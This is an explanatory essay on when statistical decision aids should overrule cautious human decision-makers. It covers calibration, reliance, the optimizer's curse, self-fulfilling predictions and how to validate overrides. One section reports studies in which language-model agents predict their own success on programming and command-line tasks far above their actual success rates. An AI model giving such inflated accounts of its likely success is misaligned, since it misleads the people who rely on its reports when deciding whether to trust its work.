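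De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when a fault had made the score wrong. This is good evidence that people can sometimes tell when an aid has made a mistake, because trained staff were making real decisions and the fault created something close to a natural experiment.

This finding conflicts less with the results for judges than it might seem to, because the mistakes were of different kinds. Someone with the same file may be able to spot a miscalculated score, such as a very low one for a family with a long history of serious reports. The bail algorithm was mostly working properly, and its mistakes were cases that turned out differently from most cases like them, which are much harder to foresee. People who are good at spotting miscalculated scores can therefore still do harm when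 they overrule a tool that is working properly.

The result also concerns what staff decided, not what happened to the children afterwards. If staff followed 80% of correct scores and 60% of wrong ones (invented figures), they would be responding to the errors but still accepting most of them. Whether their freedom to overrule the score helped overall would depend on how common the errors were. If 5 scores in 100 were wrong, staff would reject 2 of them and 19 correct ones.

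People may also pay attention to a prediction only when it is extreme. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. Ignoring a mid-range score is often reasonable, because it gives little reason to change one's mind. But if a decision breaks even at a probability of 50%, the difference between 45% and 55% determines which option is better.

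### Too little trust, or trust in the wrong cases

A person who does worse than her aid may trust it too little in general, or she may trust it about the right amount but in the wrong cases. These problems look the same in a final score, but *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to separate them.

The analysis covers only cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, since otherwise there is nothing to choose between. A person's reliance level is the share of these cases in which she goes with the AI. The analysis compares her results with those of an ideally rational chooser who sees the case and both answers and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right.

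Suppose a doctor and an aid disagree in 100 cases about whether an operation will succeed, so exactly one of them is right each time. The aid is right in 54 of the 60 routine cases but only 16 of the 40 unusual ones. The doctor can tell which cases are unusual.

| How the disagreements are settled | Routine cases that go the aid's way | Unusual cases that go the aid's way | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
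| Always by the doctor | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Always by the aid | 60 | 40 | 70 |
| By the ideal chooser | 60 | 0 | 78 |
| By Dr A | 36 | 24 | 54 |
| By Dr B | 30 | 0 | 54 |

Dr A follows the aid in 60 cases, which is the right number, but spreads them evenly across routine and unusual cases. Dr B follows it in only 30 cases but chooses them well. Both average 54 correct answers.

Guo and colleagues measure each problem by asking how well an ideal chooser would do if she had to follow the aid exactly as often as the real person does. Call the ideal chooser's score R, her score under this restriction Rm, and the real person's score B. Let R0 be the better score of always following the aid and never following it. Then

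loss from the wrong amount of trust = (R − Rm) / (R − R0)

loss from trusting the wrong cases = (Rm − B) / (R − R0)

For Dr A, R and Rm are both 78, so her loss comes entirely from trusting the wrong cases. For Dr B, Rm is 54, so his loss comes entirely from trusting the aid too little. Either loss is 24 correct answers, or three times the 8 that the best possible teamwork could add to the aid alone. (Guo and colleagues call the second quantity discrimination loss, but it concerns the person's ability to tell good advice from bad, not the aid's discrimination.)

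The two doctors need different help. Dr B might improve if someone showed him the aid's record. The same record could make Dr A follow the aid more often, but she needs to learn which cases it gets wrong. Letting the aid settle every disagreement would raise both doctors to 70 but rule out any chance of reaching 78. That is worthwhile if they can't learn, but not if a little training would get them most of the way to 78.

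Guo and colleagues applied their method to participants' answers from three existing experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even the ideal chooser gained almost nothing from hearing their opinions. It would therefore be unfair to blame the participants for failing to improve on the AI.

In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants answered questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Together, they did better than either did alone. Bansal and colleagues suspected that people relied on the AI too much when it explained its answers. Guo and colleagues agree that participants followed it slightly too often, but find that this reduced their performance very little. Participants achieved only a small part of the possible gain from working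 with the AI, mostly because they accepted its advice on the wrong questions.

However, the ideal chooser is a very high standard. Guo and colleagues treated the experiment's own data as the full truth about each question in these reanalyses, so the ideal chooser in effect knows which answer turned out to be right, which no real person could match. They reached the same conclusions with a more modest version of the ideal, but the exact size of the missed gain is still uncertain.

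In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to estimate the chance that a defendant would be rearrested and to predict whether he would be. People were better at estimating the probability than at making the yes-or-no prediction, and the same estimate didn't always lead to the same prediction. Similarly, the surgeons corrected their estimates of risk but recommended the same operations. An aid might therefore help by consistently applying a person's own cutoff to the probability.

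### How often do people and machines beat either alone?

Guo and colleagues cite eight studies in which people working with an AI did worse than the AI would have done alone. Bansal and colleagues' experiment shows that this doesn't always happen, and its design suggests why. A sensible combination can beat both the person and the machine if they are about equally good and make different mistakes. But when the machine is much better, people who depart from its predictions will probably be wrong most of the time, as most of the bail judges were.

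Researchers don't yet agree on how to measure good reliance, so their results are hard to combine. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people followed an AI's good advice and rejected its bad advice. Attempts to improve people's reliance, such as adding explanations, had positive effects in seven of the studies, negative effects in five and no clear effect in six. Raees and Papangelis also point out that a person can score well by blindly following an accurate AI, even though she contributes nothing and will follow it just as readily when it fails.

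Twenty of those 22 studies used novices, who are unlikely to know much that an AI doesn't, so the results are a poor guide to what a surgeon or an experienced loan officer could add. There is less evidence about experts, and it isn't especially favorable to them. Angelova and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which an algorithm's predictions didn't make professional radiologists more accurate on average unless the radiologists also received contextual information. Similarly, the few bail judges who improved on the algorithm did so by making good use of facts it didn't have. An aid's overall record may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy in cases where such experts disagree with it, so those cases need a separate calibration check.

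## How does overruling caution go wrong when the predicted odds are wrong?

The case for overruling a cautious person often relies on repetition. When the true chance of success is 50%, someone who takes the running example's gamble 100 times has only a 0.6% chance of losing overall. But suppose the aid is wrong and the true chance is 30%. Each action then gains 100 three times in ten and loses 60 the other seven:

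0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 60 = −12

A hundred such actions lose 1,200 on average. They make money only if 38 or more succeed, which happens about 5% of the time, so whoever overruled the refusals will very likely end up worse off than the person who refused.

| Number of actions | Chance of an overall loss if the true chance of success is 50% | Chance of an overall loss if it is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% |
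| 10 | 17% | 65% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 95% |
| 1,000 | almost none | over 99.9% |

Repetition averages out luck, but it can't average out an error that every prediction shares.

Usually nobody knows whether an aid has such an error. Suppose an aid gives every case a 50% chance of success, but its predictions are equally likely to be all 20 points too high or all 20 points too low. A single action is as attractive as before, with a 50% chance of success and an average gain of 20. A hundred actions still gain 2,000 on average, but the chance of an overall loss rises from 0.6% to about 47%, because the overall result now depends almost entirely on the direction of the error.

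Even so, accepting is still the right choice for some people. The 100 actions gain 5,200 on average if the aid's predicted odds are too low, and lose 1,200 on average if they are too high. The man who counts an overall loss double should still accept, but someone whom a loss of 1,200 would ruin should not. He could also start with a few actions and watch the results. If only 6 of the first 20 succeed, he has lost 240 and has good reason to stop, since results that bad would occur only about 6% of the time if the aid were accurate. Stopping early is harder when results arrive slowly, as when a bank makes thousands of loans before the first ones go bad.

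### Language models that forecast their own success

Language models provide recent examples of shared error. Someone who gives a programming task to an AI agent, a language model that works with little supervision, may want to know how likely it is to succeed. The easiest way to get an estimate is to ask the model.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 difficult programming tasks. One copy of each model wrote the code, and another reviewed it and estimated the chance that it worked.

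| Model | Average predicted chance of success | Actual success rate | Average payoff in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | −4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | −25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | −17 |

The last column applies the running example's payoffs to the actual success rates. All three average predictions are far above the risk-neutral break-even of 37.5%, but the actual success rates are all below it. A manager who used these predictions to overrule a sceptical engineer would have lost money with any of the models.

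Asking several models didn't help much. Before any work began, all three made the same forecast of success or failure for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of these shared forecasts were right. When prompted to look for bugs in the finished code, they made the same forecast for 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those forecasts were right.

Someone who knows the size of a shared error can correct for it. Kaddour and colleagues found that a standard statistical adjustment almost eliminated GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error. But its reviews barely distinguished good code from bad, with an area under the curve of 0.58. Most of its corrected predictions would therefore be close to 35%, which a manager could have learned from the overall success rate.

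These models are no longer the newest, but later work finds the same problem. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their chances of success before attempting command-line tasks. On one set of tasks, predictions exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set, all the models predicted lower odds, but their success rates fell further, so the gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested models on 1,140 short programming tasks, and every model overestimated its success rate. Most still predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve.

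All three studies concern models that judge their own work, which is different from predicting whether a patient will survive. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) covers a broader range of predictions. It reports that a model's probabilities within one domain are often consistently too high or consistently too low, the sort of error that repetition makes worse. It also finds that a model's performance varies greatly between questions about the same dataset. A hospital that has checked a language model's predictions of survival therefore can't assume that its predictions of complications are equally good.

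### Why the highest estimates are often too high

An aid with no overall bias can still mislead people who act only on its most promising predictions.

Imagine a hospital that offers many different operations. Their true success rates centre on 50% and typically differ from it by about 10 percentage points. The aid estimates each rate from about 25 past patients, which adds a random error of about 10 points. It estimates one operation's success rate at 70%. This could be an operation that really succeeds 70% of the time, or one that succeeds 60% of the time and had a lucky run of patients. Operations with a true rate of 60% are much more common, so luck probably explains part of the estimate. The best guess is

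average + [spread² / (spread² + error²)] × (estimate − average)

where the spread is the typical variation in the true rates. Here the spread and the error are equal, so the fraction is one half, and the best guess is 50% + ½ × 20% = 60%.

Decision analysts call this kind of disappointment the optimizer's curse, after a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. If a person chooses the highest of three estimates and the options are equally good, the chosen estimate will be too high by 0.85 times the typical error on average. If three operations each succeed half the time and the typical error is 10 points, the best-looking one will have an average estimated success rate of 58.5%. With 30 options, the overestimate is about twice the typical error, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, so the best-looking of 30 such operations would have an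 estimated success rate of about 70%.

The problem shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) explains that a faulty simulation made the published figures too small. When the true values are one typical error apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 of that error, not the 0.22 first reported.

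Correcting for the curse can change a decision. The man who counts losses double has a break-even probability of about 54.5%, so an operation estimated at 57% looks acceptable to him. After the correction, though, the best guess of its true success rate is 53.5%, so he should decline. The estimate would have to be above 59% to justify the operation.

The correction can also make acting more attractive. An operation estimated at 30% probably did worse than its true rate by chance, and the best guess of that rate is 40%. A risk-neutral person who compared the raw 30% with her break-even of 37.5% would wrongly decline it. The correction can also change the choice between two operations. An estimate of 62% from 2,500 patients contains very little random error, so that operation is probably better than one with an estimate of 70% from 25 patients.

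Investors face the same problem when they pick a strategy because it did best in past data. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) shows that the usual estimates for options chosen this way are biased and the usual confidence intervals are unreliable. If a company tests dozens of strategies and shows its investment committee only the best one, a committee member has good reason to doubt the forecast return, even if she can't find an error in the analysis.

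Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust every estimate before choosing, as the formula does. Commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it is often unclear what average and spread to assume. A hospital with many operations can estimate both from its own records, but a company considering a one-off investment mostly has to guess. A well-calibrated aid has already made the adjustment, so someone who acts only on its highest predictions won't be disappointed on average.

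### How sure are the football models?

The models used to judge football coaches also rely on noisy estimates. In *Analytics, have some humility*, Brill, Yurko and Wyner asked how often the recommended fourth-down choice would change if the historical data had turned out a little differently.

Brill and his co-authors fitted their model of a team's chance of winning to 229,635 first-down plays. Those plays come from only 4,101 games, and all the plays in a game share one result, so they estimate that the data is worth about half as many independent plays. To measure the uncertainty, they made 101 new datasets by randomly resampling the games and the drives within them. They then fitted a model to each dataset and counted how often the same choice came out best.

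Brill and his co-authors called a recommendation confident if at least 83% of their refitted models produced it, and uncertain if fewer than 67% did. From 2018 to 2022, 48% of fourth downs had a confident recommendation and 27% had an uncertain one. In one 2023 game, New England trailed Indianapolis by four points and had fourth and 3, 17 yards from the goal line. A popular public model rated going for it a "strong" choice that would raise the chance of winning by 3.6 percentage points. Brill and his co-authors estimated the gain at 1.1 percentage points, and 44% of their refitted models favored the field goal.

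They argue that nobody should criticise a coach for ignoring an uncertain recommendation. This is fair to the coach, but uncertainty about the model isn't a reason to kick. He has to choose something, and if he has no information that the model lacks, an estimated gain of 1.1 points still slightly favours going for it. But very little extra information, such as an injury to a blocker, would be enough to justify the kick.

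Coaches still look too cautious after allowing for this uncertainty. They followed confident recommendations to kick 91% of the time, but confident recommendations to go for it only 49% of the time. If they were mainly rejecting uncertain advice, we would expect the second figure to be much higher. The paper also notes that success rates haven't fallen as teams have gone for it more, which suggests that teams had been passing up good opportunities.

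The resampling only measures how much the advice depends on luck in the data. If all 101 models leave out the same factor, they can all give the same wrong advice. For example, the public data round the distance to whole yards and don't record which play the team was planning, though the exact distance and the choice of play can both greatly affect the chance of success.

### A refusal can be evidence

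An aid can be right on average but badly wrong in the disagreement cases, where it favours acting and the person would decline. Say it gives 100 cases an 80% chance of success, and 80 of them would indeed succeed. People accept 80 of the cases and decline 20:

| | Cases | Would succeed | True success rate | Aid's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 80 | 72 | 90% | 80% |
| Declined | 20 | 8 | 40% | 80% |
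| All | 100 | 80 | 80% | 80% |

The aid is perfectly calibrated across the 100 cases, but in the 20 that people decline, it predicts an 80% success rate when the true rate is 40%. With the running example's payoffs, overriding those refusals would gain an average of 68 per case if the prediction were right. It actually gains only 4 per case, and each action is worth −32 to someone who counts losses double.

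An administrator would see no sign of the problem, because the visible record covers only the 80 accepted cases. The aid predicted an 80% chance of success for these cases and 90% succeeded, so its predictions look too low. The administrator could easily take this as a reason to override more refusals.

Many aids also learn only from cases in which somebody acted. An aid trained on the 80 accepted cases might predict a 90% chance of success for all 100. That would match the observed success rate but be 50 points too high for the 20 refused cases. Wey and colleagues faced this problem with declined kidneys.

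The prediction is wrong for the refused cases because the people who refused them had information it didn't reflect. They refused 12 of the 20 cases that would have failed (60%) but only 8 of the 80 that would have succeeded (10%), so a case that would have failed was six times as likely to be refused. The aid's 80% means odds of 4 to 1 in favour of success. Dividing those odds by six gives 4 to 6, or a 40% chance of success for the refused cases.

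If people had been equally likely to decline cases that would have succeeded and cases that would have failed, their refusals would have carried no information, and the aid's 80% estimate would have held for the declined cases too. The bail judges' refusals seem to have been closer to uninformative. The child welfare staff evidently did have useful information, since they were less likely to follow scores that had been miscalculated.

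A person needs to know less to be right to refuse when the predicted odds are close to break-even. At a predicted 80%, a risk-neutral person should go ahead despite a refusal unless refusals are at least 6.7 times as common among failures as among successes. At a predicted 50%, a ratio of 1.7 is enough to justify stopping. An institution that overrides refusals even when the prediction is only slightly above break-even is assuming that the people it overrules know almost nothing about which attempts will fail.

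Random errors cause problems when the aid and the doctor disagree, even if the doctor has no special knowledge. If they make independent estimates and the aid's is much higher, one likely reason is that the aid overestimated the odds. The doctor may also have underestimated them, and how far to trust each estimate depends on which of them usually makes larger errors.

### When is an aid worse than no aid?

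Whether a wrong prediction does harm depends on a person's break-even probability, the chance of success above which acting is worthwhile. If success gains 100 and failure loses 60, that probability is 37.5% for a risk-neutral person and about 54.5% for someone who counts losses double. Suppose the aid predicts a 60% chance of success when the true chance is 45%. The risk-neutral person should act either way, so the error does her no harm. The person who counts losses double acts only because of the error, and the action's expected value to him is −21.

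Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, studied such errors with simulated patients. They judged each model by its net benefit, which in the terms of the running example is

net benefit = (successes acted on − w × failures acted on) / all cases

The weight w is p*/(1 − p*), where p* is the break-even probability. When p* is 37.5%, w is 0.6, because a failure loses 60 for every 100 that a success gains. Net benefit is then the average payoff divided by 100. Van Calster and Vickers call a model harmful if its net benefit is lower than that of acting in every case or in none.

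In their simulations, miscalibration always reduced net benefit, but models that overestimated the chances of success became harmful only to people whose break-even was above the overall success rate. Without a model, these people would decline every case and lose nothing, whereas an overoptimistic model leads them to accept bad cases. People with a low break-even would accept every case anyway, so the model's optimism changes few of their decisions. Overoptimistic models are therefore most dangerous to the cautious people an institution might want to overrule.

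Models that underestimated the chances had the opposite effect and sometimes harmed people with a low break-even point. Models whose predictions were too close to the average lost some of their value but never became harmful. Good discrimination also limited the damage from miscalibration.

For a yes-or-no decision, calibration matters most at the break-even point, the threshold for acting. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proves that if higher scores go with higher risks, rescaling scores that are already calibrated at that threshold can't improve the decisions. An aid that gives 95% to cases with a true chance of 80% does no harm to someone who would act at 40%, because they would act either way.

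Models often become miscalibrated when they are used in a new place. Van Calster and Vickers used records of 150 patients in Norway to build a model for men who had received chemotherapy for testicular cancer. It predicted the chance that their remaining lymph nodes contained only benign tissue, in which case surgery would bring no benefit. They tested the model on 315 patients in Indiana, where only 27% had benign tissue, compared with 52% in Norway. The area under the curve fell from 0.85 to 0.77, and the predictions were too extreme. For anyone who would skip surgery only if the chance of benign tissue reached a minimum set somewhere between 65% and 90%, using the model was worse than assuming nobody's tissue was benign. Recalibrating it to the Indiana patients removed the harm.

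They also cite a British validation of the Framingham score, which predicts heart disease and stroke. The version in the national health guidelines overestimated patients' ten-year risk. By the net benefit measure, doctors who treated only patients with a predicted risk of about 20% or more would have done better to treat nobody.

Validations can also mislead. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* points out that chance variation in the sample can make a sound model look harmful or hide the harm done by a bad one. A hospital that tests an aid on a few dozen patients may not learn much about whether the aid's predictions are safe to follow.

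### Predictions that hide their own mistakes

If people act on an aid's wrong predictions of success, the failures eventually show up in the results. Wrong predictions of failure can be harder to detect, because they may cause the failures they predict.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer. It decides to treat those likely to live longest and builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it would have helped.

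Some invented numbers show why the hospital might not notice. Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and radiotherapy only helps those with fast-growing ones:

| Tumour | Survive six months when everyone gets radiotherapy | Survive six months under the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing | 40 | 20 |

The new policy causes 20 additional deaths in the first six months. Over the same period, the model's area under the curve rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the difference between the two groups has grown. A hospital that monitored only discrimination would conclude that the model had improved.

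Checking calibration would reveal a change, since the model predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients now survive. But the hospital might respond by lowering the prediction to 20%, which would make the harmful policy look even more justified. Van Amsterdam and colleagues study a simplified setting with just two groups of patients, where the hospital had previously treated either everyone or no one. They prove that a model in this setting can be calibrated both before and after the hospital starts using it only if it changes no treatment decisions, or changes them only where treatment makes no difference. A model that stays calibrated in this setting has therefore not helped anyone. Most real hospitals don't fit these conditions, so the proof doesn't cover them.

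*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a more realistic example, a rule that denies an artificial lung to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the model puts people who have had stem-cell transplants in this group, they don't get the treatment and more of them die. Artificial lungs may later improve enough to save such patients, but nobody will find out while the rule remains in force. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, raise a similar concern about patients in a coma. If doctors withdraw life support because they predict a poor outcome, the patient's death appears to confirm the prediction.

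An aid's predictions can also seem wrong when its warnings help doctors prevent illness, because the patients it flagged as high-risk stay healthy. A 2023 preprint by van Amsterdam and colleagues mentions this possibility in connection with Wong and colleagues' 2021 validation of a widely used commercial model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Poor performance in such a validation may mean that the product works less well than its buyers expected, or that doctors are already acting on its warnings, and buyers can't tell which from the accuracy figures alone.

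Deferring to caution can also keep wrong predictions in place. A decision aid trained on the results of past refusals may predict that certain patients will do badly, when earlier patients like them did badly because nobody treated them. Its low predictions will then support further refusals, and an institution that overrides refusals only when the predicted odds are high will never correct those predictions. Overriding a refusal at least produces an outcome that someone can check against the prediction.

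### Staking too much on a good chance

An investor usually decides how much to risk as well as whether to invest. If the predicted odds of success are too high, she may risk too much and lose money even when the bet is favourable.

The Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956, gives the stake that makes money grow fastest over a long series of bets. In an even-money bet, a win pays as much as a loss costs. If a bettor stakes a fraction f of her money each time and wins with probability p, the growth rate per bet is

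p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The best stake is f = 2p − 1. If she trusts an aid that predicts a 70% chance of winning, she stakes 40% of her money. If the true chance is 60%, the best stake is only 20%.

| Stake | Typical growth per bet if the true chance is 70% | Typical growth per bet if the true chance is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of her money | 8.6% | −0.2% |
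| 20% of her money | 6.3% | 2.0% |

At a true chance of 60%, the larger stake slowly loses money in a typical series. Over 100 bets with 60 wins, $1,000 shrinks to about $780 with the larger stake and grows to about $7,500 with the smaller one. The bettor was right that each bet favoured her, but a win multiplies her money by 1.4 and a loss by 0.6, so one of each leaves her with 84% of what she had. She needs more than 60 wins in 100 to avoid losing money.

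The average outcome is very different from the typical one. With the 40% stake, her average wealth still grows by 8% per bet, because a few extremely lucky series of bets win enormous sums. A risk-neutral investor would therefore be happy with that stake and would prefer to bet everything, but most people would rather avoid a strategy that usually loses money.

Halving the stake protects the investor against overestimated odds at little cost. Her money still grows by 6.3% per bet if the aid was right, and it grows as fast as possible if the aid was 10 points too high. This is one of the strongest reasons for caution about an unproven aid, and it requires no dislike of risk beyond wanting steady growth. But a surgeon can't reduce a patient's exposure by doing part of an operation. A hospital could try the aid's advice on a few patients first, but each of them would still bear the full risk.

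### What caution costs as insurance

Demanding better odds than the payoffs require also protects against an aid that overestimates the chance of success. Suppose a risk-neutral manager acts only when the predicted chance is above 54.5%, although she would break even on average at 37.5%. The aid can then overestimate the chance by up to 17 percentage points without leading her to take an action that loses money on average.

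She pays for this protection whenever the aid is right. Each time she refuses an action with a true 50% chance, she gives up an average of 20. How much she should worry about the aid depends on how likely it is to be wrong. Let q be the probability that its 50% is really 30%, and assume it is otherwise accurate. Acting is then worth

(1 − q) × 20 − q × 12 = 20 − 32q

This is positive when q is below 62.5%. A risk-neutral manager who only suspects that the aid is wrong should therefore still act. She can justify refusing on these grounds alone only if she thinks the aid is probably wrong by this much.

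More caution is sometimes justified. Kaddour and colleagues asked language models for one estimate before the work started and another after it finished, and found that using the lower one improved calibration for GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5. But it is usually better to correct the prediction than to become more cautious in general. If an aid's record shows that it overestimates by 20 points, the manager can subtract 20 and use her ordinary break-even. General caution would also make her reject good advice from an accurate aid.

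Refusing protects against a bad aid only if refusing is safe. In the invented kidney example, the patient has an 85% chance of doing well if she accepts and 70% if she waits. If the aid is 10 points too optimistic about both, the true figures are 75% and 60%, and she should still accept the kidney, even though her doctor would be right to distrust both numbers.

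## What should an aid have to show before it may overrule anyone?

A hospital that wants an aid to overrule its surgeons should first check that the aid is calibrated near the break-even point, where a small error can change the decision. It should then check that this holds for its own recent patients, because the aid may have been trained on data from other hospitals or earlier years. Finally, it should check the cases where the aid and the surgeons disagree, since an override affects only those.

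The final check is by far the hardest, because refused cases have no results until someone goes ahead with some of them. Old records are usually enough for the other checks.

Some aids fail at the outset because their developers report only how well the aid separates higher-risk cases from lower-risk ones. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, an appraisal of AI tools for antibiotic resistance, argues that such an aid can rank patients for review but can't support a rule such as "treat everyone above 30%".

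### Reading a calibration plot

A calibration plot uses past cases with known results to show the share that succeeded at each predicted chance of success, usually as a smooth curve. Predictions run along the bottom and observed success rates up the side, so the curve follows the diagonal if the aid is well calibrated. If the curve is below the diagonal at 70%, the aid is too optimistic about those cases. A person whose break-even chance is 70% should care a lot about that error and very little about one at 20%.

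*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) summarises the plot with two numbers. The calibration intercept should be 0, and a negative value means the predictions are too high overall. The calibration slope should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, which often happens when a model has learned accidental patterns from too little data. In an example from *Perioperative risk scores*, such a model predicts a risk near 100% for patients whose real risk is 75%, and near 0% for patients whose real risk is 25%. The curve can stray from the diagonal even when both numbers are close to their targets, so the curve is worth checking too.

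Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with each outcome for a reliable curve. If 80% of operations succeed, a hospital needs about 1,000 operations to collect 200 failures.

A hospital shouldn't choose between aids only by how well they rank patients by risk. In a study of 2 million British patients, the guideline version of the Framingham score for heart disease and stroke ranked people about as well as QRISK2, with areas under the curve of 0.776 and 0.771. But because Framingham overestimated the risk, a treatment threshold of 20% would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

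A single pass-or-fail test is a poor substitute for the plot. Van Calster and colleagues advise against the popular Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares predicted and observed numbers in groups of patients. Its p-value doesn't show the size or direction of an error, and the test often misses real problems. Other tests can reject a sound model. Ebrahim (2026), in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression*, reports simulations in which a well-known alternative wrongly rejected a correct model 12% of the time, instead of the intended 5%, when one record in a thousand was corrupt, and 63% of the time when ten were. A few data-entry errors could therefore lead a hospital to rebuild a good aid.

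### Correcting an aid for local use

An aid that fails locally may only need adjusting. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether patients with chest pain have obstructed coronary arteries. Its developers used data from 18 European and American centres, where 31% of patients had the disease. In Innsbruck, the model's predictions were too high on average, even though more patients there (44%) had the disease. They were also too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.63. A hospital therefore has to compare predictions with its own results to work out the correction, because its overall disease rate isn't enough.

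The usual method is logistic recalibration. It works with log odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is a probability:

corrected log odds = a + b × predicted log odds

The hospital estimates a and b from its own past cases. Changing a moves all the predictions up or down, while changing b spreads them out or pulls them together. Suppose the real odds of success are two-thirds of the predicted odds in every case. Then b is 1, a is ln(2/3), and a predicted 60% (odds of 3 to 2) becomes 50%. In the running example, the man who counts losses double would accept at 60% but decline at 50%. If instead a is 0 and b is 0.5, the corrected odds are the square root of the predicted odds. A predicted 90% (9 to 1) falls to 75% (3 to 1), and a predicted 10% rises to 25%.

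The smallest correction that works is usually the best, because every extra number the hospital estimates adds error. According to *Learning from drops*, a review of prediction in cancer studies, changing the intercept, *a*, can be enough if the aid still ranks patients well and only the underlying risk differs. One model for predicting coronary aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease needed only this correction, since 2.4% of patients had the outcome in one Chinese city and 9.7% in another. If the aid weighs patients' characteristics wrongly for the new setting, the hospital may have to re-estimate the whole model. Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019), in *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, developed a test for choosing among such corrections that accounts for how little data a hospital may have.

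*Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proposes giving more weight to past cases near the decision threshold. This makes the aid more accurate there, but it uses less of the data, so the estimates of a and b are noisier. The paper also gives a quick check of whether recalibration is worthwhile. The hospital keeps the payoffs fixed, tries every possible cutoff on its past cases, and compares the best result with the result from its current cutoff. If the two are within about one standard error, recalibrating probably won't help much.

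Recalibration of this kind applies the same correction to every case with the same prediction, so it cannot fix an aid that is wrong mainly when people disagree with it. For example, if people accept the good cases among those predicted at 80% and refuse the bad ones, no single corrected number is right for both groups.

### Noticing when an aid goes out of date

Even a well-corrected aid may not stay accurate. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* cites EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery and quickly became outdated as patients' outcomes improved. An aid that is outdated in this way overstates the danger of operating. Statisticians call the growing gap between predictions and results calibration drift.

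A hospital can detect drift by redrawing the calibration plot for recent patients. A self-updating model of survival for COVID-19 patients in New York was checked on the latest 2,000 patients, and this window moved forward 500 patients at a time. The model updated whenever its error passed a set limit, and the updated versions always did better than the originals.

This is harder when results take years to arrive. A monitoring service for AI tools that read chest X-rays tracks the tools' output instead, adding up small deviations from the expected pattern until the total crosses a limit. That can give an early warning, but a rise in predicted disease could come from a change in the tool or in the patients. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that American and European regulators stress monitoring but don't specify how to detect a decline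 in performance.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that an ordinary statistical test, repeated indefinitely, will eventually reject even a stable model. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten tests on separate batches of patients have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Lowering the rate for each test to 0.5% cuts the overall chance to about 5%, but makes real drift harder to detect. Farran's monitor limits the chance of a false alarm however long it runs, though it was slow to detect some changes that affected only part of the data.

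### How many refused cases are enough?

Suppose a success gains 30 and a failure loses 70, so that acting breaks even at 70%. The hospital tries the aid's advice in some disagreement cases and 80% of them succeed. That looks good enough, but with only ten cases it could easily be luck. The usual 95% interval extends on either side of the observed rate by

1.96 × √[s × (1 − s) / n]

where s is the observed success rate and n is the number of cases. To exclude 70%, this margin has to be smaller than 10 percentage points:

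n > (1.96 / 0.10)² × 0.8 × 0.2 ≈ 61.5

So the hospital needs about 62 cases. This number depends heavily on how far the observed rate is from the break-even point. An observed rate of 75% would require 289 cases, while a rate of 85% would require only 22. By coincidence, the running example also needs 62 cases if half the tested cases succeed, because its risk-neutral break-even point is 37.5%.

The hospital should plan for more than 62 cases. The simple formula slightly underestimates the number needed, and a more accurate one, the Wilson interval, requires 81. Luck matters more, because even if the aid's true success rate in these cases is 80%, the observed rate will often be lower. A test of 62 cases would then have only a 53% chance of excluding 70%. To raise that chance to 80%, the hospital would need about 150 cases.

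The 150 cases have to be ones where the aid and the decision-maker disagree. If they disagree in only one case in ten, it will take about 1,500 cases to find 150. The disagreements should also come from many decision-makers, since 150 refusals by one nervous surgeon are weak evidence about other surgeons.

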